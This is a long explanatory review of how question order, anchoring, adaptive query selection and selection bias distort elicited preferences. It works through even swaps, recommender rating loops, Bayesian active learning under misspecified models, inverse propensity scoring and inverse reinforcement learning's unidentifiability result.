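A procedure is path dependent when its result depends on the order or direction of its steps. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016) tested for this in an experiment with real people, reported in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*. Different paths systematically led participants to different choices, which careless answers alone could not explain. They attributed the difference to the accumulated effect of successive biased swaps, and the biases in individual swaps to loss aversion and the measuring stick effect.

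Both biases also occur outside even swaps. *Loss Aversion and Scale Compatibility in Two-Attribute Trade-Offs* (2002) found significant evidence of both in medical decisions, even though the experiment was designed to make such inconsistencies less likely. The size of the effects varied between trade-offs, so the fixed factors of 1.3 and 1.2 above are a simplification. An analyst who tried to correct people's answers by dividing them by a constant would often get it wrong.

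Weights can drift in the same way. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path Dependence in Operational Research*, describe a person who cares equally about three attributes but doubles the weight of whichever one is used as the reference in a comparison. With the first attribute as the reference, the person rates it twice as important as the second, and with the second as the reference, they rate it twice as important as the third. An analyst who chains these answers together gets weights of 4 : 2 : 1, because the two doublings multiply and make the first attribute look four times as important as the third.

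One more question would correct this. If the analyst also compares the third attribute with the first, using the third as the measuring stick, the person makes the third twice as important as the first. The three answers then contradict each other, and the weights that fit them best are 1 : 1 : 1. The contradiction also alerts the analyst to a problem that the first two answers could not reveal, because two ratios between three attributes can never conflict, however biased they are.

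### The pull of the first value

Anchoring is the influence of a first value or option on later judgements. People start from the first value and tend to adjust too little. In a questioning procedure, the analyst or the software often supplies that value.

*The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods* (Buchanan and Corner, 1997) compared two ways of solving a production-scheduling problem with three objectives. In the Zionts-Wallenius method, the person starts from a given solution and repeatedly picks a direction of improvement, until none of the directions offered appeals to them. In free search, the person can examine any possible solution and has no fixed starting point. The starting solution significantly affected which solution people chose with the Zionts-Wallenius method, but not with free search.

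This suggests that a method's structure affects how much its starting point matters. Free search may still involve anchoring, since a statistically insignificant effect could be real and someone exploring on their own has to look at some solution first.

*Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2025) reports a more detailed experiment. The researchers asked 320 people from six European countries to imagine choosing a flat by rent and commuting distance. They used midvalue splitting and randomly assigned each person to one of five groups, which differed only in the values suggested at the start. In the high-anchor group, for example, people first considered whether a fall in rent from €1,500 to €1,340 was worth more to them than one from €1,340 to €700. They answered the same question with €1,180 in place of €1,340, and then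 gave their own midpoint, the rent at which the two falls would be worth the same to them.

The table shows the average midpoints, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest rent or distance in the range and 1 is the highest.

| Suggested rents | Midpoint for rent | Midpoint for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Low (€860, then €1,020) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| None | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Low, then high (€860, then €1,340) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
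| High, then low (€1,340, then €860) | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| High (€1,340, then €1,180) | 0.49 | 0.45 |

The low-anchor and high-anchor groups differed significantly on both rent (by about 0.6 standard deviations) and distance (by about 0.4). The groups with no suggested value were very close to the low-anchor groups, so most of the difference seems to have come from the high anchors.

On the full range of rents, midpoints of 0.42 and 0.49 correspond to €1,036 and €1,092. This €56 difference affects the whole curve. Suppose a flat costs €1,036 a month and is 11 km from work, and the two attributes have equal weights. If straight lines join the points, the flat's total value is 0.50 with the low-anchor averages and about 0.56 with the high-anchor averages. A flat with the lowest rent and the longest commute is worth 0.50 either way, because the ends of each value function are fixed at 0 and 1. A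 high anchor therefore favours flats that are middling on both attributes over flats that are excellent on one and terrible on the other.

Sun and colleagues tested this in their experiment. They adjusted each person's ranges so that rent and distance had equal weights, and had the person describe a middling flat that was exactly as good as two extreme ones. All three flats should then have had a value of 0.5. The calculated value of the middling flat was lowest in the low-anchor group and highest in the high-anchor group. If the value differs from 0.5, the middling flat is ranked above or below two flats that the person had just said were equally good.

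After finding the midpoints, the analyst usually checks whether they are consistent with each other. This check would not catch an anchor that shifted all the midpoints in the same direction, because they would still be consistent. Detecting the shift requires a second group with a different anchor.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the exact numbers. Everyone in a group got the same two suggestions whatever they answered, whereas a real analyst would respond to what the person said. The researchers also excluded 84 of the 404 people who finished the questionnaire because their midpoints were outside the range or all identical, so many people evidently found the task hard to follow, even without an anchor.

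### Anchors in the weights

The trade-off procedure has a starting point, though no suggested answer. The person imagines an attribute at its worst level and improves it until two options seem equally good. If they stop too soon, the weights will be wrong in a way that depends on which attribute the analyst uses as the reference.

Suppose a person's true weights are 0.5 for rent, 0.3 for commute and 0.2 for size, and every adjustment ends at a score 10% too low. If the analyst compares everything with rent, the most important attribute, the ratio of commute to rent comes out as 0.54 instead of 0.6, and the ratio of size to rent as 0.36 instead of 0.4. If the analyst compares everything with size, the least important attribute, the same 10% error has a different effect:

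| | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Everything compared with rent | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Everything compared with size | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The attribute in the middle gets less weight in the first procedure and more in the second. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) predicted this pattern in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* and tested it on 336 people, who weighed three attributes of a flat. Anchoring had a significant effect on the weights. Each person went through both procedures, so differences between individuals could not explain the result.

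Nobody knows a person's true weights, so *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making* (Rezaei, 2020) used a task with a right answer to test two simpler weighting methods, SMART and Swing, on students. In SMART, people start scoring from the least important attribute, and in Swing, from the most important. According to Sun and colleagues, students using either method gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones. An analyst therefore can't assume that two methods with opposite starting points will err in opposite directions.

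The order of questions doesn't always matter much. In *Is the best–worst method path dependent?* (Mazurek, Perzina and colleagues, 2023), 846 students in Czechia and Poland estimated how many times larger one shape was than another. In the best–worst method, people compare every item with the best one and with the worst one, here the largest and smallest of six shapes. Some students started with the largest and some with the smallest, and both groups' average answers put all six shapes in the correct order. A third group saw the shapes arranged differently, and its averages put 2 of the 15 pairs the wrong way round. But judging areas is easier than judging how much a shorter commute is worth, and it gives people little reason to be loss-averse.

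### When the starting point is a predicted rating

Recommender systems often show a user a predicted rating just before asking for the user's own. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) had users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, re-rate films. Some of the predictions shown matched the user's earlier rating, and others were deliberately too high or too low. Users tended to rate towards the prediction whether it was accurate or not, although they could detect that a system was manipulating its predictions.

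In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) found the same pull towards the predicted ratings in three laboratory experiments, where people rated television programmes or jokes at the time they saw them. A prediction might be useful information when someone is rating a half-remembered film, but it gives them no information about how much they have just enjoyed a joke. The more the prediction was distorted, the further ratings moved, roughly in proportion. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just copying any number in front of them.

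This creates a feedback loop if the system learns from the ratings. Suppose a user would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, and that seeing one moves the rating 30% of the way towards it. If the system predicts 4 stars, the user gives 3.3. The prediction was wrong by a full star, but the system records an error of only 0.7, so it looks more accurate than it is and corrects itself less than it should.

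In this simple case the error fades with each round. If the system now predicts 3.3, a similar user gives 3.09. The error persists if something keeps pushing the predictions up. Suppose the site always displays one star more than its estimate, to make its films look attractive. The ratings then settle about 0.43 stars too high, where the error e satisfies e = 0.3 × (e + 1). The display would add only 0.3 stars the first time, but each round of inflated ratings feeds into the next estimate. Since recommenders also use one person's ratings to make predictions for others, the inflation can reach people who never rated the film.

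Here the obvious fix is to hide the prediction until the user has rated the item.

### Removing or balancing the anchor

Analysts can try to make people resist their biases, for example by warning them or paying them for accuracy. According to Sun and colleagues' review, these efforts often have limited success, and changing the structure of the task has worked more consistently. Most remedies in decision analysis change the task.

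The simplest remedy is to suggest no starting value. Another is the counter-anchor, suggesting a low value and then a high one, or the reverse. Sun and colleagues tested all three versions (no starting value and the two counter-anchor orders) on people in their 2025 experiment. For rent, the midpoints fell between those of the low-anchor and high-anchor groups, as the researchers had hoped, and the three versions did not differ significantly. For distance, the two counter-anchor groups ended up significantly lower than the high-anchor group, but they were at or slightly below the low-anchor group rather than between the two.

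The right midpoint is also hard to know. The researchers treat a middle result as a sign that the remedy worked, which is reasonable if low and high anchors distort people's answers equally. But if the high anchor caused most of the distortion, as the no-anchor results suggest, a counter-anchor could pull people away from an answer that was already about right. Leaving the anchor out seems safer, though people may then use their own, such as a rent they remember paying.

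The corresponding remedy for weights is the best–worst trade-off. The analyst compares every attribute with the most important one, then with the least important one, and calculates the weights that best fit both sets of answers. Sun and colleagues found in their 2026 experiment that this method reduced the anchoring effect.

In the worked example, averaging the results of the two procedures would bring the weight on commute close to the true 0.30, because one procedure makes it too low and the other too high. But no average would correct the importance of rent relative to size, which both procedures overstate because they share the comparison between the most and least important attributes.

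### Choosing a better path

The remedies for even swaps are meant to make the errors in individual answers cancel out, though each answer stays as biased as before. Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin (2020) propose four in *On preference elicitation processes which mitigate the accumulation of biases*. They point out that the person doesn't have to change how they answer, and the analyst doesn't have to adjust the answers afterwards.

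One approach is to rotate the reference point, so that the same flat is not the standard for every attribute. In the example, the person could change X to match Z's size and then change Z to match X's condition. With the same biases as before, X ends up at €738 and Z at €726, so Z is chosen again.

Another approach is to use a virtual reference option, an imaginary flat in the middle of the real ones. If every flat is converted to a 35 m² flat in condition 2, X and Z both need some changes, but neither needs all the improvements. X ends up at €764 and Z at €763. The person chooses correctly, but by only €1, when the real difference is worth €40 a month. With slightly stronger biases, they would still have chosen wrongly.

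The third remedy is to measure trades in something that is the same for every option. If all the flats have a 60-minute commute, the person can express every trade in minutes. They will still give minutes too much weight, but this now affects rent, size and condition alike. Finally, after crossing off flat Y, the person can go back to the original descriptions of X and Z, which discards any errors that have built up so far.

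The evidence for these four comes from simulations. Lahtinen and colleagues simulated decision makers with known weights and both biases, gave them thousands of randomly generated sets of options, and counted how often each method led to the same choice as an unbiased process.

| Method | Same choice as without bias |
|---|---|
| One real option as the reference throughout | 86% |
| Virtual reference | 92% |
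| Virtual reference and an irrelevant measuring stick | 94% |
| Rotating reference, irrelevant measuring stick and restarting | 93% |
| Virtual reference, irrelevant measuring stick and restarting | 98% |

The last method needed about twice as many swaps as the others. The new methods' advantage over the ordinary method grew with the number of attributes, as one would expect if the biases build up with each swap.

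The simulated people had only the two biases that the remedies were designed to cancel, so these percentages should not be taken as estimates of how often real people choose wrongly. In a related simulation study, *Simulaatiotutkimus kognitiivisten vinoumien vaikutuksen vähentämisestä Even Swaps –menetelmässä*, Jenytin (2016) warns against fitting the techniques too closely to known biases, because people may have others. The ordinary method was not the best in any of the situations simulated in that study, but Jenytin also calls for practical tests of whether the techniques are simple enough to use. Someone who has to express the value of a bigger kitchen in minutes of commuting may give a less biased but much less certain answer.

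Doubling the number of questions also makes people tired. Mustajoki and Hämäläinen (2005), in *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier*, instead try to reduce the number of swaps. Their software builds a rough model of the person's preferences during the process and uses it to help spot options that are practically dominated. With fewer swaps, fewer errors accumulate, but the errors on the shortest path may all favour the same flat.

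### Several starting points, or a deliberately poor one

If an analyst suspects that the starting point matters, they can run the procedure again from a different one. Lahtinen and colleagues trace this advice for interactive methods to Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius in 1990. If the person reaches the same option from two very different starting points, the choice is probably not just a result of where they began. If they reach two different options, they can compare those directly. But the second run is not fully independent, because people remember their first choice and may want to appear consistent.

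*NAUTILUS method* (Miettinen, Eskelinen and colleagues, 2010) introduces a method that changes the kind of starting point instead. Most interactive methods start from an efficient option, meaning one where nothing can improve without something else getting worse. Every move from there involves a loss, so a loss-averse person is likely to stay close to wherever they started.

In NAUTILUS, the person starts from a point that combines the worst values among the efficient options. For the three flats, this would be an imaginary flat with 30 m², in condition 1, at €900 a month. At each step the person says which attributes they most want to improve, and the method moves part of the way towards an efficient option that fits the answer. It moves a quarter of the way when four steps are left, a third when three are left, and so on, until the last step reaches a real option. Every attribute improves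 along the way, so the person never has to accept a loss to move.

This way, the person is never asked to accept a loss, but the decision still involves losses. Each step towards a low rent puts some of the largest flats out of reach, and the person may not notice because everything on the screen is getting better. The early steps still matter, so it helps if the person can go back and try another direction. The original case for NAUTILUS rests mainly on psychological findings on loss aversion and anchoring. To show that it leads to better choices, researchers would have to give people the same problem with NAUTILUS and with an ordinary method, vary the starting points, and see which method made the final choices depend less on them.

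## Does choosing the most informative question skew what is learned?

It can, but mainly when the system has the wrong model of how the person decides or answers. With the right model, well-chosen questions lead to the same result as random ones and usually get there sooner.

The procedures in decision analysis mostly follow a fixed script. Many newer systems instead use active query selection, choosing each question based on the answers so far.

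### How a system picks its next question

The system starts with a set of utilities the person might have, or a probability distribution over them. It estimates how much each question would narrow these down, asks the one that should narrow them down most, updates on the answer, and repeats.

A common measure of narrowing is the expected information gain:

gain(q) = H(w) − average over possible answers r of H(w | q, r)

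Here w is the unknown weight and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). Suppose a flat hunter's weight on cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If answers are always correct, asking whether the weight is above 0.5 gains 1 bit, while asking whether it is above 0.9 gains only 0.47 bits, because the answer will probably be no. In practice, the system would ask the first question by showing two flats that tie at a weight of 0.5 and asking which is better. Ten questions that each halve the range would narrow it to less than a thousandth of its original width.

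Some systems respond to an answer by deleting every utility that disagrees with it. The utilities that remain are called the version space. Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007), in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, describe this idea in market research, where the answers narrow the possible values for a product's features to a many-sided region. A Bayesian system instead keeps every utility, making those that fit the answer more probable and the others less probable.

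### One wrong answer

Suppose the person's true weight is 0.6, but they mistakenly say in their first answer that it isn't above 0.5. Their later answers are all correct. The table compares a system that deletes weights with a Bayesian system that assumes 10% of answers are wrong. The first system asks about the midpoint of the weights that remain, and the Bayesian system asks about the weight with half the probability on either side.

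| Answer | Deleting: question | Weights left | Bayesian: question | Probability that w > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (wrong) | Above 0.5? | 0 to 0.5 | Above 0.5? | 10% |
| Yes | Above 0.25? | 0.25 to 0.5 | Above 0.278? | 18% |
| Yes | Above 0.375? | 0.375 to 0.5 | Above 0.401? | 32% |
| Yes | Above 0.438? | 0.438 to 0.5 | Above 0.470? | 58% |
| Yes | Above 0.469? | 0.469 to 0.5 | Above 0.571? | 92% |

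The first system's estimate can never rise above 0.5, however many truthful answers follow. The system won't detect the error, because it only asks about weights it still considers possible, and the answers to those questions never contradict the first answer. With each answer, it becomes more certain that the weight is a little under 0.5.

In the Bayesian system, the wrong answer leaves a 10% chance that the weight is above 0.5. Each truthful "yes" then makes weights below the one asked about nine times less likely relative to those above it. After three truthful answers, the system gives weights above 0.5 a combined probability of more than half, and it next asks about a weight of 0.571, which the other system has ruled out.

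Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, measured the effect of wrong answers in simulations with 1,000 options and a 10% error rate. A method that treated answers as hard constraints found the person's best option in 28% to 60% of runs, depending on the number of criteria. A Bayesian method found it in 97% to 100% of runs, but asked about twice as many questions. Finding the second-best option counted as a failure, even though with 1,000 options it may be almost as good as the best, so the loss to the person could be smaller than the gap between the methods suggests.

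The Bayesian method also took several seconds to choose each question. Escamocher and colleagues' alternative counts how many of the person's answers each set of weights contradicts, and keeps every set whose count is within two of the lowest. It was about as accurate, and its faster version took 0.04 seconds per question.

Allowing for errors helps with occasional slips, but not with an anchor that shifts every answer in the same direction.

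### Informative questions and a wrong model

A more lasting problem arises when no setting of the model can reproduce the person's answers. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, draw on a statistical result from the 1960s about where estimates end up in this case. With enough answers, the fitted parameter approaches

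θ* = argmin over θ of E[KL(P(r | q) ‖ P_θ(r | q))]

P(r | q) is the real probability that this person gives answer r to question q, and P_θ(r | q) is the model's probability for the same answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between the two distributions and is zero only if they are identical. E is an average over the questions the system asks.

If the model is right, some θ makes the mismatch zero for every question. It then doesn't matter which questions the system asks most, as long as together they distinguish the possible values of θ. If the model is wrong, the fitted value is a compromise, and questions asked more often have more influence on it.

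Suppose a person would need €400 a month off their rent to accept a one-hour commute, but only €100 for a half-hour one, because their dislike of commuting grows with the square of the time. The system asks what reduction they would need for a commute of x hours, and assumes the answer is β × x plus random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread for every question, minimising the KL mismatch means choosing the β that gives the smallest average squared error.

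The most informative question is always about the longest commute. An answer that is €50 too high raises the estimate of β by 50/x, so the error changes the estimate least when x is largest. If the longest commute on offer is an hour, the system will keep asking about hour-long commutes.

| Questions | Fitted β | Half-hour commute | One-hour commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's true values | | €100 | €400 |
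| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 hour | 300 | €150 | €300 |
| Always about 1 hour | 400 | €200 | €400 |

Now the person has to choose between a flat next to the office and one half an hour away that costs €180 less. They should take the cheaper flat, since avoiding the commute is worth only €100 to them. The evenly spread questions lead to that choice, but the most informative ones lead to the flat next to the office. If the system had assumed β × x², both sets of questions would have led to the cheaper flat.

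The informative questions still have two advantages here. They give exactly the right value for a one-hour commute, so they would be the better choice if every flat were an hour away. They also reduce random error faster. If each answer has a standard deviation of €200, the typical error across all commutes after four answers is about €93 with the informative questions and €110 with the evenly spread ones. The two errors are equal after eight answers. After 100 answers, the typical error is €74 with the informative questions and €49 with the evenly spread ones, because random error has almost gone and most of what remains comes from the wrong model.

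Sloman and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulated choices between gambles. In each question, a simulated person accepted or refused a gamble that could win or lose money. The system assumed that people followed expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice. When they did, adaptive questions reached the best predictions sooner than random ones. When they followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, adaptive questions led to systematically worse predictions across the full set of 200 gambles. The bias was generally larger when the system's model was further from how the simulated people chose.

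Assuming that people answer more randomly than they really do reduced the bias. The model then fits the real answers less badly, but it also learns less from each one, so asking adaptively saves less time.

A system with a wrong model uses it both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, therefore add two conditions to the usual information gain. Their rule favours questions that resemble the cases the system will later face, and questions where correcting the estimate should offset the model's built-in error instead of adding to it. The rule gave the best predictions in three simulated problems, none of which involved preferences. In two of them it also chose the least representative questions of any method, so a set of questions can't be judged only by how closely it matches later cases.

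### When the choice does no harm

Choosing questions adaptively means that the data depend on earlier answers, which sounds like a source of bias in itself. Bayes' rule shows why it need not be. After two questions,

P(u | q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂) ∝ P(u) × P(r₁ | q₁, u) × P(q₂ | q₁, r₁) × P(r₂ | q₂, u)

The third factor is the probability that the system asks q₂ after hearing r₁. The system picks q₂ from information it already has, so this factor is the same for every possible u and cancels out. *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing* makes this argument for adaptive market research and concludes that an analysis that uses the data only through the likelihood, such as a Bayesian one, can ignore how the researcher selected the questions.

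Other ways of estimating preferences lack this protection. One popular rule picks pairs of products that the person is expected to value almost equally. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (2004) proves that, for products with two yes-or-no features, this rule biases the estimated value of both features upwards, and that the bias is proportionally larger for the less important one. If a person cared more about a balcony than a parking space, the estimates would understate how much more they cared about the balcony.

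The two results are compatible because the proof concerns how estimates behave on average if researchers repeat the survey many times with the same person, while the Bayesian argument concerns what to conclude from the one set of answers they have. The Bayesian argument also relies on P(r | q, u) being right, so it doesn't help with the commute example.

### Preferences that change or vary

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examined how well active selection works for moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, when several of its usual assumptions fail. In a study they cite, people made such choices over ten daily sessions, and many weighted the patients' features noticeably differently from one session to the next. On some repeated questions, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the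 person's own usual choice.

Keswani and colleagues simulated people who answered up to 50 comparisons, then tested how well the system could predict their answers to 1,000 others. They compared random questions with two active methods, a Bayesian one and one based on version spaces, which asked about the pair closest to its current dividing line between "prefers the first" and "prefers the second". The system always assumed that utility was a weighted sum of features.

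| Simulated difficulty | Active selection compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Preferences change once, 5 features | The Bayesian method usually recovers and does better |
| Preferences change after 20 or 30 questions, 10 features | Both methods often do about the same or worse |
| The person uses if-then rules | The Bayesian method does slightly better with many features; both do the same or worse with few |
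| A few features interact, or a few are missing from the model | Both methods do better |
| Many features interact or are missing | The advantage shrinks or disappears |
| Random error in the answers | The Bayesian method does better even with a lot of error; the other only with a little |
| Weights vary randomly from question to question | About the same at almost every level of variation |

Active selection most clearly did worse than random questions when someone with many features to weigh changed their mind late. By then the system had chosen 20 or 30 questions to identify preferences the person no longer held. The answers to random questions were outdated too, but the system hadn't tailored those questions to the old preferences.

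The last two rows don't compare varying weights and errors in answers on equal terms, which may be why varying weights look worse for active selection. Features ranged from 1 to 10, so a small change in a weight can produce a large change in utility. If feature values are spread evenly over that range, the same noise setting disturbs a typical comparison about four times as much when it applies to the weights as when it applies to the answers.

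Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could ignore early answers or give them less weight, though the designer would have to know in advance that preferences were likely to change. They also suggest allowing for more complicated preferences. Simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) support this second suggestion. A linear model stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of preferences wrong, whereas a more flexible model kept improving. Noise increased the number of questions needed but made active selection more useful relative to the alternative.

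### When people choose what to answer

The Bayesian argument that selection is harmless assumes that the system chooses each question using only answers it has already seen. This assumption fails if people's preferences affect which questions they choose to answer.

Suppose a music service asks 1,000 users to rate jazz from 1 to 5. Half would give it 5 and half would give it 1, so the true average is 3. If 80% of the fans respond but only 20% of the others do, the service gets 400 fives and 100 ones, so the average is 4.2, and asking more users would not lower it at the same response rates.

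The standard correction is to divide each observation by the probability of seeing it. This is called inverse propensity scoring. The 400 fives count as 400 / 0.8 = 500, the 100 ones count as 100 / 0.2 = 500, and the average is 3 again. Gupta and colleagues' simulated recommender, which asks new users about topics, applies the same correction to its prediction errors:

loss = (1 / number of user–topic pairs) × Σ (error on an observed rating / probability of observing it)

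Gupta and colleagues built the simulation from the ratings of 15,400 users of a music service and grouped the songs into artificial topics. They trained on ratings of songs users had picked themselves and tested on ratings of randomly chosen songs. With 25 topics, reweighting cut the average prediction error from 1.30 to 0.83. But the quality of the top three recommendations, measured by a standard score on which 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.746 to 0.751.

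In a second, fully artificial dataset, reweighting again reduced the prediction error at every level of selection bias. It improved the rankings when the bias was strong but made them slightly worse when the bias was weak. A recommender uses the ranking to choose what to show, so much of the improvement in the estimates would not have changed what users saw.

Reweighting also needs every relevant answer to have some chance of appearing. It can't recover the views of people who never respond to a survey, or the answers to questions a system never asks because it always picks the single most informative one. In the commute example, the system has no answers about half-hour journeys to count more heavily. If it picked one question in ten at random, it could give those answers more weight and recover the estimate that evenly spread questions would produce, although a few answers with very large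 weights make an estimate erratic.

A question can also narrow down the options without mattering to the person. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Towards Fair Conversational Recommender Systems* that a film recommender may keep asking about length because the answer quickly shortens the list. A user who doesn't care about length may answer anyway. The systems the paper describes then drop every film that doesn't match the answer, which can remove the film the user would have liked most.

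### Adaptive questions with real people

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, whose designers decide how wrong the model is. The COVID-19 study mentioned earlier, *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested adaptive questions on 193 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Participants compared policies for allocating critical care beds, using figures such as life-years saved and survival rates by age group.

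Each participant answered ten questions chosen by an adaptive method and ten chosen at random, with unrelated puzzles in between. About half got the random questions first. The adaptive method chose the question that would most increase the worst-case utility it could guarantee the person. It also allowed for limited inconsistency, so one mistaken answer would not necessarily rule out the person's true weights. The system then used the same rule to recommend one policy from each set of answers, and asked the person which they preferred.

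Of the 155 people who had a preference, 94 chose the policy based on the adaptive questions and 61 chose the other. If the two sets of questions had been equally good, a gap this large would have come up less than 1% of the time.

This is strong evidence for adaptive questions in short surveys, because it measures whether people prefer the resulting decision, which is what matters, without needing to know their true utility. The method still did better even though it assumed that utility was a weighted sum of 16 features, which is unlikely to be exactly right for everyone. That fits the commute example, in which informative questions are better at first and the wrong model becomes the main problem only later. The study can't show what would happen after 100 questions. It also can't detect a bias that affects all pairwise comparisons, because the final test was a pairwise comparison too.

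### Building in protection

Recent methods try to make adaptive questions less fragile without losing their speed. *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian updating so that a mistaken answer can never rule out the person's true preferences. Its method also plans several questions ahead, because the question that is best on its own may not start the best series.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) addresses the problem of a wrong model by planning for the worst case. The aim is to find questions that remain informative even if reality differs from the model in the most unhelpful way.

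Another approach looks for good options that the questions may have missed. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor planning radiotherapy, who sees a few plans at a time and adjusts targets and limits for things such as the dose to the bladder. One part of the system narrows the search around these adjustments, while another looks outside that region for strong plans that would have been missed by following the doctor's feedback alone.

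A system can also correct its starting beliefs before it asks anything. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, a robot first learns from demonstrations, in which people often neglect something, such as how close a mug gets to a person. With standard active selection, the robot would start with a confident but wrong belief about that distance and use its early questions to correct it. The new method identifies the neglected features and resets the robot's beliefs about them to "unknown", so the robot asks about them straight away under the usual information-gain rule. In simulations with few questions, this was up to 30.8% better than standard active selection, and it also helped in a study with real users.

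A language model plays a small part in this method by estimating which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot then assumes these features have weights close to zero, so it has little reason to ask about them. If the language model wrongly labels something the person cares about as irrelevant, the questions may never bring it up. Other researchers have used language models to choose the questions, which would give the model's assumptions even more influence over what the person can say.

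Sloman and colleagues recommend testing whether the model fits and including some exploratory questions. A few random comparisons can serve both purposes. If the person's answers match the system's predictions less often than its model implies they should, the model is probably wrong, and the questions it rates as most informative may be less informative than they look.

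## Can a system learn preferences without asking, or correct for the way it asked?

A system can learn preferences without asking, or correct for the way it asked, but only with assumptions about people that it can't get from the data alone. If it learns by watching what people do, it has to assume how their wishes lead to their actions, and correcting their answers requires an assumption about what they meant.

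### Learning from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. An IRL system records what the person did in each situation and what else they could have done. It then works out how someone with each possible reward function would have acted, and favours the reward functions that make the observed behaviour likely.

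*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes how the approach developed. The first versions, from the early 2000s, looked for the reward function under which the person's behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. Later versions mostly assume that the probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its value. This is the formula from the flats example, except that the person chooses among all the courses of action open to them rather than between two options on a screen.

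Suppose someone can drive or cycle to work, and drives on 90% of days. With β = 1, the formula gives

u(drive) − u(cycle) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2

so the system concludes that the person prefers driving. Nobody asked a question, so no wording, starting value or order of options could have influenced the result. People don't even have to be present. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that can reach its goal by a paved path or across a carpet. If people have been using the place and the carpet is still spotless, they have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

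This protection is weaker when the system also influences what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018) describes a researcher who watched videos of political rallies for her work and found YouTube queuing up increasingly extreme ones. A system that learns from what people watch next is partly observing the effect of its own suggestions.

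### Habits, mistakes and missing options

The 2.2 in the commuting example measures how strongly the person tends to drive, which may not be how much they prefer it. Suppose the 2.2 includes a contribution of 3 from habit. The real difference in utility is then 2.2 − 3 = −0.8, so the person prefers cycling and would cycle on 69% of days without the habit. Watching them for another year would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise, but it wouldn't separate habit from preference.

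The person might also wrongly believe that cycling takes an hour. Or their bicycle might be broken, so that driving was their only option and shows no preference. A comparison question shows the person the options, whereas an IRL system has to work out which options the person had and knew about.

Some biases follow a known pattern. One example, from Davey's interview with the researcher Owain Evans, is time inconsistency. In the evening, many people want to get up early and exercise, but in the morning they want to stay in bed. A system can look for this pattern if its designers include it in the model. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and his colleagues built models that infer a person's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning.

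Other cases are harder. Evans describes someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a friend's last-minute invitation to a party. Going might reflect a bias, or the person might value living for the moment. He thinks telling the two apart is difficult or even impossible in general.

### Any preference can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't settle such cases. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy: p(R) = π. The planner contains all the person's reasoning, habits and biases. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume that the system already knows what the person would do in every situation. It still can't tell which planner and reward function produced the behaviour. For someone who always drives to work, these explanations all fit:

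| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does whatever has the highest reward | Prefers driving |
| Has a strong habit of driving | Prefers cycling |
| Does whatever has the lowest reward | Prefers cycling |
| Drives whatever the rewards are | No preference |

The proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward, so the behaviour is compatible with every reward function.

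Other ambiguities in IRL are less serious. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option is best, so a system doesn't need the scale of the rewards. If it only has data on how someone commutes in dry weather, it can collect more when it rains. But Armstrong and Mindermann's system already has a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

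The paper also uses an earlier theorem to show how bad the resulting decisions could be. For any policy the system follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible for any policy under any reward function. Since behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, the system can't rule out this one.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Some of the explanations in the table seem contrived, but choosing the simplest explanation may not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. By this measure, some of the contrived explanations are among the simplest.

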